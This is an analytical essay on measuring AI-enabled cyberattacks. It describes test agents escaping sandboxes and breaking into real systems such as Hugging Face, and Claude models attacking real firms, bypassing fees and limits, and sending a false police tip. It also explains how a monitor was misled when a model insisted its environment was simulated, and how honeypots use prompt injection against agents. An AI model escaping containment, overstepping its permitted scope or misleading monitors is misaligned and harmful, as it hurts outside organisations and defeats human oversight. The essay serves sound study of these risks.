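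The incident also gives some reason to doubt capability scores. If agents can get the answers to ExploitGym without doing the tasks, a high score may reflect cheating. Working out how to cheat also takes skill, but not the skill the test was designed to measure. Testers would need to check how a model reached its answers before treating a rise in scores as progress in hacking.

The evidence of weak containment is just as strong. OpenAI had several warnings, restarted the tests after an earlier compromise, and ran them without the monitoring it already used elsewhere. The same models might have damaged nothing outside OpenAI if they had been better isolated, but a much weaker model would probably have failed to escape the same sandbox.

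Training also contributed. OpenAI found that during one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them when their normal tools did not work. Some received rewards for solving tasks this way, which reinforced the behavior. The reinforcement affected the model's tendencies, which are separate from its capabilities.

A simple formula shows how these causes combine:

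escapes = runs × share in which agents try to get out × share of attempts that succeed

Running more agents raises the first term. Training can raise or lower the second. The third depends on both the models' hacking ability and the strength of the containment, so it can stay level while both improve. Neither a single incident nor a yearly count of escapes can separate these effects. If OpenAI's new controls work, it may have fewer escapes in 2027 even if its models are far better at hacking.

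## Anthropic's search for incidents it had missed

Two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests, and later found a fourth it had missed. A much larger search found no more. Anthropic keeps transcripts of what a model wrote and did in each run, so it could search the same records again with better methods. Comparing the searches gives some idea of how many incidents remain undetected, a number that is much harder to estimate for crimes.

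### Three searches of the records

In each of these tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. Irregular, which also assessed GPT-6 Astra, supplied the test environments.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found the three incidents, the earliest from April. They took place in six runs, and in four of these, all from one test, Claude attacked the same company. Anthropic contacted the three victims on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion.

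Anthropic had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts quickly, but the agents missed some from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting material for METR, the research non-profit, to review. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. By 9 September, this search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

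| Search | Transcripts covered | Incidents found | New incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | 3, in six runs | 3 |
| August | Those the July search had overlooked | 1, in one run | 1 |
| Wider scan, reported in September | 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million | 4, in seven runs | 0 |

A search can miss an incident because it never looks at the right transcript or because it looks and fails to recognise what happened:

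share of incidents found = share in the transcripts searched × share of those recognised

The January incident was a failure of the first kind. Searching more transcripts helps catch such incidents, but not ones that the reviewer reads and misjudges.

Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling works well for finding common problems but often misses rare ones. A company that reviewed a random 1% of its transcripts would have a 93% chance of missing all seven of these runs. With a 10% sample, the chance would be 48%.

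### Why the rate can be 1 in 23,500 or 82%

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Other published figures suggest that the same kind of behaviour is far rarer or far more common.

| What was counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke into real systems | 141,006 runs in the July search | 1 in 23,500 |
| The same, with the January run added | 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed | 1 in 1.3 million |
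| The same | 481 million transcripts in the wider scan | 1 in 69 million |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations | 43 runs of Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute | 21% |
| Runs with a severely harmful action in a simulation | 150 runs of Mythos 5 | 82% |
| The same | 150 runs of Opus 5 | 31% |
| The same | 150 runs of Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

The 21% comes from a separate incident, which the institute disclosed on 4 August. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and that the model's usual hacking safeguards were off.

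The last three rows come from a simulation in which Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents on a realistic but fake internet. The model could complete the task only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like deceive a person, plant malicious software or break into an outsider's system.

The rates differ so much mainly because of what is in the denominator. The simulation puts the model in a dangerous situation every time, while most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave it no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. One can write the overall rate as

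harmful runs / all runs = share of runs with dangerous conditions × share of those in which the model does harm

If the second share were 82%, dangerous conditions would have to arise in about 1 in 19,300 runs to produce the rate from the July search. If it were 31%, they would have to arise in about 1 in 7,300. These figures are illustrative, because the real incidents involved several models and the simulation was not an exact copy.

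Estimating how many outsiders a testing programme will harm requires the overall rate and the number of runs. The rate in the simulation is more relevant for predicting what happens when a tester leaves the internet open and sets an impossible task. Adding millions of harmless transcripts to the denominator lowers the overall rate without making any model safer.

Counting incidents per run also ignores how long each run lasts. The seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and a model that works for a day has more opportunities to cause an incident than one that stops after five minutes. If models start working for longer, incidents per run could rise while incidents per hour stay the same.

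The rate of 1 in 23,500 is uncertain even for the tests it covers. Four of the six runs had the same cause, a fictional target with nearly the same name as a real company, so they are hardly independent. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives 1 in 47,000. With so few incidents, chance alone gives that rate a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000.

### What the tests suggest about newer models

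In July, Anthropic noted that its internal research model, the newest of the three involved, had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. This gave the company some hope that more advanced models would behave better. Its researchers later reran the model from the point where it had stopped, and it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the first result was apparently lucky. The same model can act differently from one run to the next, which is a reason to be careful about comparing models by what each did in one real incident.

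The simulation gives a better comparison because every model faced the same kind of task. The rates for older models ranged from 21% for Opus 4.6 to 39% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 reached 82%, but later models fell back to the earlier range or below it, with Sonnet 5 at 12%. So the models have become better at hacking without becoming steadily more willing to do it where they shouldn't. Anthropic thinks it made a mistake in training Mythos 5 by leaving out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task.

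The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. In every harmful run, the model also wrote that at least part of the situation was fake. This was true of the simulation but false in the real incidents where models wrote the same thing.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version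 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of its tests.

This suspicion could bias the result in either direction. A model may act more carefully than it would in real work if it thinks its behaviour is being judged, which would make the 3.1% rate too low. But it may also decide, as Mythos 5 did, that its surroundings are fake and an attack would hurt nobody, which would make the rate too high. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is encouraging, but it doesn't show that accidents in real use will fall thirteenfold.

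### Estimating a total from two searches

Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, called capture-recapture. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish and find marks on 10. A fifth of the second catch has marks, so the original 100 were probably about a fifth of all the fish, and the lake holds about 500. In general,

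estimated total = first catch × second catch / number in both

The same method can estimate how many incidents two searches both missed. The smaller the share of incidents that both searches found, the more there probably are that neither found.

Anthropic's July search found three incidents, the wider scan found four, and three were in both. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. The same calculation for runs gives 6 × 7 / 6 = 7. By either calculation, Anthropic has found all the incidents and runs.

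This is a weak result, because the formula gives the second search's count whenever that search finds everything the first one found. It would have given four even if both searches had missed the same hundred incidents.

The method assumes that finding an incident in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Anthropic broke this assumption by running both searches itself, with similar tools, and looking for signs of internet access in both. The people who designed the wider scan also already knew about all four incidents, and would presumably have fixed the scan if it had missed one. Finding the January incident again was therefore a check that the scan worked, and can't count as an independent discovery.

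Some incidents are also easier to find than others, which can make the estimate too low. Suppose there were 20 incidents, four obvious and 16 subtle, and each of two searches found all the obvious ones plus two subtle ones that the other missed. Each search would have found six incidents, with four in common, so the estimate would be 6 × 6 / 4 = 9. The true total is more than twice that, even though neither search influenced the other.

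An outside group could do a better second search if it chose its own methods and did not use Anthropic's list of known cases. METR might be able to do this, since Anthropic has agreed to give it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. But METR already knows about the four incidents, so it would have to keep them from guiding its search.

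Anthropic could also hide artificial incidents in its records and count how many the scan finds. If the scan found 40 out of 50, its detection rate for incidents of that kind would be about 80%. The scan did find all four known incidents, but that is a small test. A scan that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The scan is also meant to find incidents that earlier searches missed, and those may be harder to detect.

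### What a search that finds nothing can rule out

A search that finds no incidents limits how high the true rate could be, but does not prove that it is zero. If each run independently has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without an incident, the rate is probably below 1 in 100.

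METR (2026) ran an initial scan of its own evaluations in August and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders. The strength of this result depends on how many runs the scan covered. Zero incidents in 3,000 runs would suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000, while zero in 300,000 would suggest one below 1 in 100,000.

Anthropic's wider scan found no further incidents among about 481 million transcripts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 160 million transcripts for the rate of further incidents like these. But if only one transcript in a thousand gave the model any chance to attack an outsider, the relevant number of transcripts is 481,000 and the bound becomes about 1 in 160,000.

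Both bounds assume the scan would have recognised every incident. If it recognises only a share *d* of them, each bound becomes 3/(n × d). The next table uses invented detection rates and the full 481 million transcripts. Its last column shows the largest number of missed incidents that could be in the records with the scan still having at least a 5% chance of finding none.

| Share of incidents the scan recognises | Upper bound on the rate | Missed incidents it can't rule out |
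|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 160 million | 0 |
| 80% | 1 in 128 million | 1 |
| 50% | 1 in 80 million | Up to 4 |
| 10% | 1 in 16 million | Up to 28 |

If the scan detected 50% of incidents, for example, it would miss all four of four incidents about 6% of the time, but all five of five only 3% of the time. If the missed incidents resemble one another, these percentages are too low, because the scan may miss them all for the same reason.

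Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers have such a blind spot. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the three incidents from July and found that it would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

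Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result on its own, without the context of the attack, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this only about 1% of the time.

The scan of the 481 million transcripts used a different system from the monitor in this test, and it did find the Mythos 5 incident. But the scan also relied on Claude to judge what had happened, so an equally persuasive excuse could have misled it elsewhere. Having a second reviewer read the actions without the model's explanations would be a sensible check, but it would not always work better. The same monitor caught the research model's attack largely because the model wrote about the harm it had caused.

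### Less serious actions and a false police tip

The September result also depends on Anthropic's severity threshold, because it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. In separate cases, Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee requirement for data, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the four earlier incidents.

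These cases don't contradict the September scan, but they change the answer to how often Claude acts without permission. A count of intrusions might include the server commands and leave out the forms, while a count of unauthorised model actions would include both. An analyst who added the October cases to the earlier four without noticing the broader definition would see a sudden increase that had little to do with when the models acted.

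One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and filled in the form to suggest that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

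The police had not known about the tip. When they looked, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The victim therefore already had a record of the event, but nobody had reason to think that an AI company's model had sent the tip, and without Anthropic's notice they would probably never have found out.

After these cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That should reduce the number of incidents whether or not the models behave better. Anyone comparing its 2026 and 2027 figures will need to know how many runs still had live internet access.

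The dates of the incidents can't show whether accidents are accelerating either. One of the four serious incidents happened in January and the other three between April and July, but Anthropic may also have run many more tests in the later months. Outsiders could calculate a trend only if Anthropic published the number of runs with internet access each month and the hours models spent on them.

### Crimes have no complete log

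Nobody has records of criminal attacks that are comparable to Anthropic's transcripts. Victims' logs are scattered across millions of organisations, many of which delete them after a while, and some attacks leave no useful record.

Anthropic's incidents provide a little evidence of how often victims miss intrusions. Neither of the two organisations that it reached in July had noticed the intrusion. With only two cases, the share of such attacks that victims notice could still be anywhere from zero to more than three quarters. The test models may also have behaved differently from criminals, who have reasons to hide, or to announce themselves and demand money.

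#### Dwell time

Even when victims discover an intrusion, they often discover it late. *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, found that intrusions in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 days the year before.

The median dwell time leaves out intrusions that nobody has discovered. If the best-hidden intruders are never caught, the median is too low, and better detection can raise it. For example, a firm that starts finding spies who have been inside networks for a year will report a longer median. The mix of attackers also affects the median, because a ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands payment, which ends its dwell time.

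Delays in discovery also make it seem that the latest months had fewer intrusions than they did. Suppose 100 intrusions are spread evenly over a 30-day month, and victims have the same chance each day of discovering any remaining intrusion, with a median delay of 14 days. By the end of the month, they will have found about 48. If the median delay falls to seven days for the next month's 100 intrusions, victims will have found about 68 of them by the end of that month. The count would rise by more than 40% with no increase in attacks.

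An analyst can reduce this problem by waiting, or by comparing each month's count after the same delay. Neither method helps with intrusions that victims never find. The wait may also need to be long. Anthropic had the complete transcript of the January incident all along but did not discover the incident until August, about seven months later.

#### Victims who do not report

Many victims who know about an attack tell nobody outside the company. They may fear lawsuits or lost customers, or they may have paid a ransom and want to forget about it. Investigators can rarely measure how many stay silent, but the FBI could do so for the victims of Hive, a ransomware gang, after secretly gaining access to its systems in 2022. The gang's records showed whom it had attacked. In January 2023, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to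 law enforcement.

One could therefore estimate the number of Hive's victims by multiplying the number of police reports by about five. That factor may be wrong for other gangs, countries or years. Hospitals often have a legal duty to report attacks, so a gang that mostly attacks hospitals would have a smaller share of unreported victims than one that attacks small private firms. Hive's records also don't show how many of its attacks used AI, and the FBI obtained its access before ChatGPT existed.

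Capture-recapture could in principle estimate the number of ransomware victims from two separate lists, such as police records and the websites where many gangs name companies that have refused to pay. If the police know of 200 victims, the websites list 400, and 80 appear on both, the estimate is 200 × 400 / 80 = 1,000 victims.

But a company that quickly pays to keep an attack secret is less likely to appear on either list. If another 500 such victims were on neither list, the lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 1,000 when the true total was 1,500. As in Anthropic's case, the error arises because the events one search misses are often missed by the other too.

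AI could also increase the share of attacks that official counts miss. Cheap agents make small businesses worth attacking, and if those businesses are less likely than larger ones to notice or report an intrusion, the counts will increasingly underestimate the growth in attacks.

#### Decoys for AI agents

Researchers can also set up decoy computers, known as honeypots, for attackers to find. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost any attempt to access it is suspicious. Researchers can record every attempt, including failures, without depending on a victim to notice or report it.

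*Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes how two groups adapted honeypots, or decoy systems, to AI agents in late 2024. Both used prompt injection against the attacker, hiding instructions in the decoy. Reworr and Volkov used it to make agents reveal themselves, while Pasquini and colleagues used it to make them sabotage their own attack. The first method is more useful for measurement because it can distinguish an AI agent from a person or an ordinary automated program. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) lists Reworr and Volkov's study with the subtitle "Monitoring AI hacking agents in the wild".

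A network of decoys could measure AI's share of attacks directly. If 10,000 attackers tried to break into the decoys in one month and 20 proved to be AI agents, the share would be 0.2%. If the same decoys recorded 60 agents among 12,000 attackers a year later, it would be 0.5%. Press coverage and victims' willingness to report would not affect either number.

The decoys would detect only some AI-enabled attacks, though. They attract attackers who scan the internet for any weak system, like the agents used against online shops, but would probably miss spies who have chosen a particular target. They also detect AI use only when an agent is working on the decoy itself, so a person who used a model to write malware beforehand would look like any other human attacker.

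Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* mentions research in which attacking agents skip computers they suspect are honeypots. Developers are also trying to make their models ignore instructions hidden in material the models read, which protects ordinary users but could stop a decoy from exposing an attacker. Either change would reduce the number of agents the decoys identify, even if more agents were attacking real systems.

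Some newer decoys are designed more to waste an agent's time than to count agents. One system, AgentSnare, adds fake files and services as the attack proceeds, and another, AgentTrap, gives the agent a consistent series of false responses. Neither identifies the model behind the attack, which researchers would need to know to link new kinds of attack to new models. Researchers would also have to keep some decoys unchanged for years, because improving the decoys could raise the count even if the number of attackers didn't rise.

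## How government threat assessments use this evidence

Governments have to judge the threat from AI-enabled hacking without complete data. Their agencies can draw on classified intelligence and victims' confidential reports as well as published findings, so they may know things that outsiders can't check. Their public statements can therefore be hard to test, as with a joint warning by five countries in June 2026. But Britain's NCSC attaches fixed probabilities to most of its forecasts, so readers can at least compare those forecasts with what happened.

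### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is a three-page call to action, dated 22 June, from the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency heads wrote that AI was already lowering barriers for attackers and shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They also expected the most capable models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

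The statement contains no incident counts, probabilities or references. It is also unclear whether the forecast is about what models can do or how many organisations attackers will hit, and "within months" could mean three months or twenty.

The agencies may well have had evidence they could not publish. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in April, and NCSC New Zealand's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) links the warning to AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale. This suggests the agencies were reacting at least partly to the new models' capabilities. The agencies share intelligence and signed the same text, so their six signatures are not six independent assessments.

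The warning about capability has held up well. Within six months, two OpenAI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, and an open-weight model had matched a closed model from June on other ranges. The official evidence on attacks is weaker. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but gave no number.

### The NCSC's probability words

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, is easier to check because it uses the British intelligence profession's probability yardstick, in which each term for likelihood stands for a fixed range of probabilities.

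| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Without the yardstick, readers could easily misunderstand some of these phrases. For example, many people would take "unlikely" to mean less than a 25% chance.

The next table compares four of the NCSC's judgements with the evidence available by early December 2026.

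| Judgement in May 2025 | Probability | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of intrusions more effective, so threats become more frequent and intense | 95–100% | Probably right, but no count isolates AI's effect |
| A wider range of states and other groups will gain access to AI-enabled intrusion tools | 80–90% | Right, since even novices have used agents to break into organisations |
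| AI will increase intrusions by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones | 80–90% | Largely right so far |
| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | 25–35% | Has arguably happened |

The last judgement depends on what counts as "advanced". Google described a case that became public in November 2026 as the first fully automated AI cyberattack. OpenAI's test agents had already broken into Hugging Face without human direction, using previously unknown weaknesses. But that was an accident, and the NCSC was writing about hostile groups. The agents that attacked online shops worked without supervision, though many of their targets may have been easy to break into.

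Even if the event has happened, the forecast was not necessarily bad. If the NCSC calls 20 events "unlikely", five to seven of them should happen. A rival who had called this one "likely" would look only slightly better. Using the middle of each range, the rival would have given the event a 65% chance and the NCSC gave it 30%, so the outcome was about twice as probable under the rival's forecast. Many such forecasts would be needed to show which was the better judge.

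Some of the NCSC's forecasts that lacked a probability word now look less accurate. It wrote that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", but the shop hacker left agents to work for about 23 hours on a typical successful intrusion. It also wrote that in the near term, only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. That looks doubtful now that anyone can download a model able to complete a simulated attack on a company. However, the NCSC also warned in the same assessment that technical surprise was likely.

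The "almost certain" forecast is hard to check because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The NCSC had made a similar forecast for the following two years in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024. Attacks did increase over that period, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI's contribution to the growth in data theft as limited. The NCSC could be almost certain partly because it didn't specify how large an increase AI would cause, so its forecast would be correct whether the effect was 1% or 100%.

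### Newer British assessments

The NCSC has since published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, and an annual review with forecasts for the same year. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the agency thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, such as hospitals, electricity or water, by 2028. It also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then.

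In a 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The annual review called its own forecast "highly likely", but a single ransomware attack would fulfil that forecast, while the one in the lecture requires attacks on a large scale. The difference in wording therefore doesn't show that the NCSC changed its mind.

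In its annual review, the NCSC also expects attackers to use AI more to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). This is consistent with researchers having used AI to find serious flaws in PHP only weeks earlier, because the NCSC was forecasting what hostile groups would do. Many of those groups can succeed by exploiting old flaws that organisations have left unpatched.

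On 1 December, the NCSC issued another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that the warning was a response to the AI Security Institute's finding that two models had solved Zero Energy. The warning's title refers to capability, which the test measured, but an analyst who counted the finding and the warning as separate evidence of danger would be counting the same test twice.

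### Official counts of serious incidents

The NCSC's yearly figures do not show the acceleration one might expect from its warnings. The 2026 figures below come from Constantin's article, and the earlier ones come from the NCSC's 2024 and 2025 annual reviews.

| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
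| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

In the latest year, reports rose 6%, but incidents that needed support fell 21% and nationally significant ones fell 61%. That same year, models became able to complete whole attacks on simulated networks.

These figures are weak evidence against a rise in AI-assisted attacks, because they cover attacks of every kind and depend on how the NCSC sorts them. An agent that breaks into a hundred small shops might not cause any nationally significant incidents. The figures also stop at 31 August, just before the rise the NCSC later reported. Still, they do not support a claim that AI had already caused a surge in serious British incidents by the summer of 2026.

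Another official count is also easy to misread. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" from January to May 2026. That is 40 a month, while incidents of all kinds that needed the agency's support averaged 28 a month over the year to August. Either incidents were unusually frequent in those five months or the two figures use different definitions. Until the NCSC explains which, dividing one by the other won't give a reliable estimate of infrastructure's share of attacks.

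### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is. Public assessments often give only one. The NCSC's 2025 assessment gives likelihoods without confidence levels. Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, but gave no probability.

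An assessment that stated both might read like this invented example:

> Attackers are highly likely to use AI agents against more British organisations in the first half of 2027 than in the first half of 2026. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. Capability tests and incident responders' caseloads both support it, but neither directly measures the number of such attacks.

"Highly likely" means a probability of 80–90%, and "moderate confidence" means that better evidence could change that estimate considerably. If the NCSC began counting these attacks and found no increase, its analysts should lower the probability quickly. If they instead had high confidence based on years of reliable counts, one month with few attacks should barely change the estimate.

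Mythos Preview completed the range called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, or 30%. One more success would raise the rate to four in eleven, or 36%. If the institute had instead seen 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, one more would leave the rate at about 30%. The larger sample would therefore justify much more confidence in the same estimate.

ICD 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for analysts, forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst can, for example, have high confidence that an event is unlikely.

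### What each kind of finding can support

A capability test is best used as an early warning. It shows what a model can do for someone who has access to it and can get past its safeguards. Attackers may reach that point months later, when open-weight models catch up. But *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a research review, argues that tests of hacking ability do not estimate how much autonomous hacking will happen in the real world. It also does not combine exploit tests, the AI Security Institute's results and METR's time horizons into one trend, because they measure different things. An agency can reasonably use a test to forecast when an attack will become feasible, but it needs other evidence to forecast the number of attacks.

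A confirmed incident proves that something is possible. If Anthropic's account is right, the 2025 campaign showed that agents could do most of the tactical work in real espionage, and failed tests can't disprove that. However, one case can't show how often such campaigns happen. It also matters who confirmed the incident. Siddik marks factual claims about the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents as preliminary unless they have been independently corroborated. The label describes the state of the evidence, not how plausible the claim is. Government assessments could use a similar label, like the evidence grades in Miessler's list.

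Counts of reports are weak evidence of frequency, but they are still evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that attacks have doubled or stayed level, and then learns that reports have doubled. The analyst believes this had a 90% chance of happening if attacks doubled, and a 45% chance if they stayed level, because press interest has grown. The probability that attacks have doubled then rises from 50% to

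0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45) ≈ 67%

If the reports came from a survey that used the same methods each year, the chance of the count doubling without a rise in attacks might be only 10%. A doubling would then raise the probability that attacks had increased to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agency should ask how a count could have risen without more attacks before deciding how much weight to give it.

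A laboratory incident, such as the one at Hugging Face, is better evidence about models and the companies testing them than about criminals. It can show that agents are capable of a real intrusion and will sometimes attempt one without being asked. Siddik points out that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures don't establish a common technical cause or how often such incidents recur.

Woodward and Rogoyski see the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a failure of containment. They object to saying the models had "gone rogue" because it shifts attention from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. That is a fair criticism of some of the coverage. But they also write that the models did what they were instructed to do, which overlooks the agents that recognised Hugging Face was probably off limits and attacked it anyway. An assessment of this risk has to cover both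 the models' behaviour and their containment.

### Testing the model or the whole attack system

Riegler and colleagues argue that hacking ability depends on the combination of model, scaffold and test, so governments should assess whole systems. They cite a study in which the same model's success rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the scaffold. A threat assessment that names only the model therefore omits much of what determines the danger.

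They illustrate the problem with the American government's decision in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic said the ban was prompted by a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially involved asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after its own researchers tested the safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

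As Riegler and colleagues see it, the two sides lacked an agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. One could write this as

gain = success rate with the new system − success rate with the best system already available

If attackers succeed at 40% of a set of tasks with a restricted model, and at 35% with an open-weight model and a good scaffold, the restricted model adds only 5 percentage points. If they succeed at only 5% with the open-weight model and scaffold, the restricted model adds 35 points. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that scores a jailbreak zero when a public tool can produce an equivalent result.

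Tests of whole systems can't cover every scaffold, because the possibilities are endless and attackers keep some of theirs private. If testers improve the scaffold every year, they also can't tell how much of the progress came from the model. An agency could ask for two results, one with an unchanged scaffold to show the trend and one with the best available scaffold to show the current danger. The model may also matter more as it improves. On Zero Energy, the OpenAI models built some of the tools they needed, which the scaffold's designer would have to build for a weaker model.

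### Who benefits more

Officials and researchers disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and nobody has yet measured an overall advantage for either. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the evidence "more mixed than headlines suggest". Martin reports that the NCSC, in its annual review, expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. But in a later article, Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable. These judgements are compatible if the balance changes over time.

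The answer also depends on what one measures. The shop hacker's agents succeeded at about 8% of their targets. Suppose attackers try ten times as many sites next year, while better defences halve the success rate:

- this year: 1,200 attempts × 8% = 96 victims
- next year: 12,000 attempts × 4% = 480 victims

There would be five times as many victims even though defenders had become twice as good at stopping each attempt. People could cite the same data as proof that defenders are winning or that they are losing.

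Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that AI does not yet give attackers access to organisations with sound basic security. The NCSC likewise said in the autumn that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This evidence strongly supports the usual advice, but it describes past attacks. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses in July, and Zero Energy had no route deliberately left open for the attacker. Good basic security may therefore protect less well against the next models than it did against the tools criminals used in 2026.

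### How much evidence to wait for

Governments that wait for clean data could respond too late. The NCSC's figures for the year to August appeared in November and showed fewer serious incidents than the year before. A minister who relied on them would have missed the autumn's rise, and the next yearly figures are not due until late 2027. The AI Security Institute estimates that models' time horizons double in under five months, so by then the figures could describe attacks made with models that are far out of date.

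Acting on poor evidence also causes harm. A government that trusted the withdrawn MIT working paper, or took CrowdStrike's 89% figure at face value, would have misjudged AI's role in attacks. When the US government acted on one disputed jailbreak, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to two models without warning.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the action. In the simplest case, a precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than *C/L*. In one invented example, a company can spend £10,000 on faster patching to prevent a £1 million loss, so the spending is justified if the probability of the loss is above 1%. In another, withdrawing a model would cost its users £500 million and prevent £1 billion in damage, so the probability has to be above 50%.

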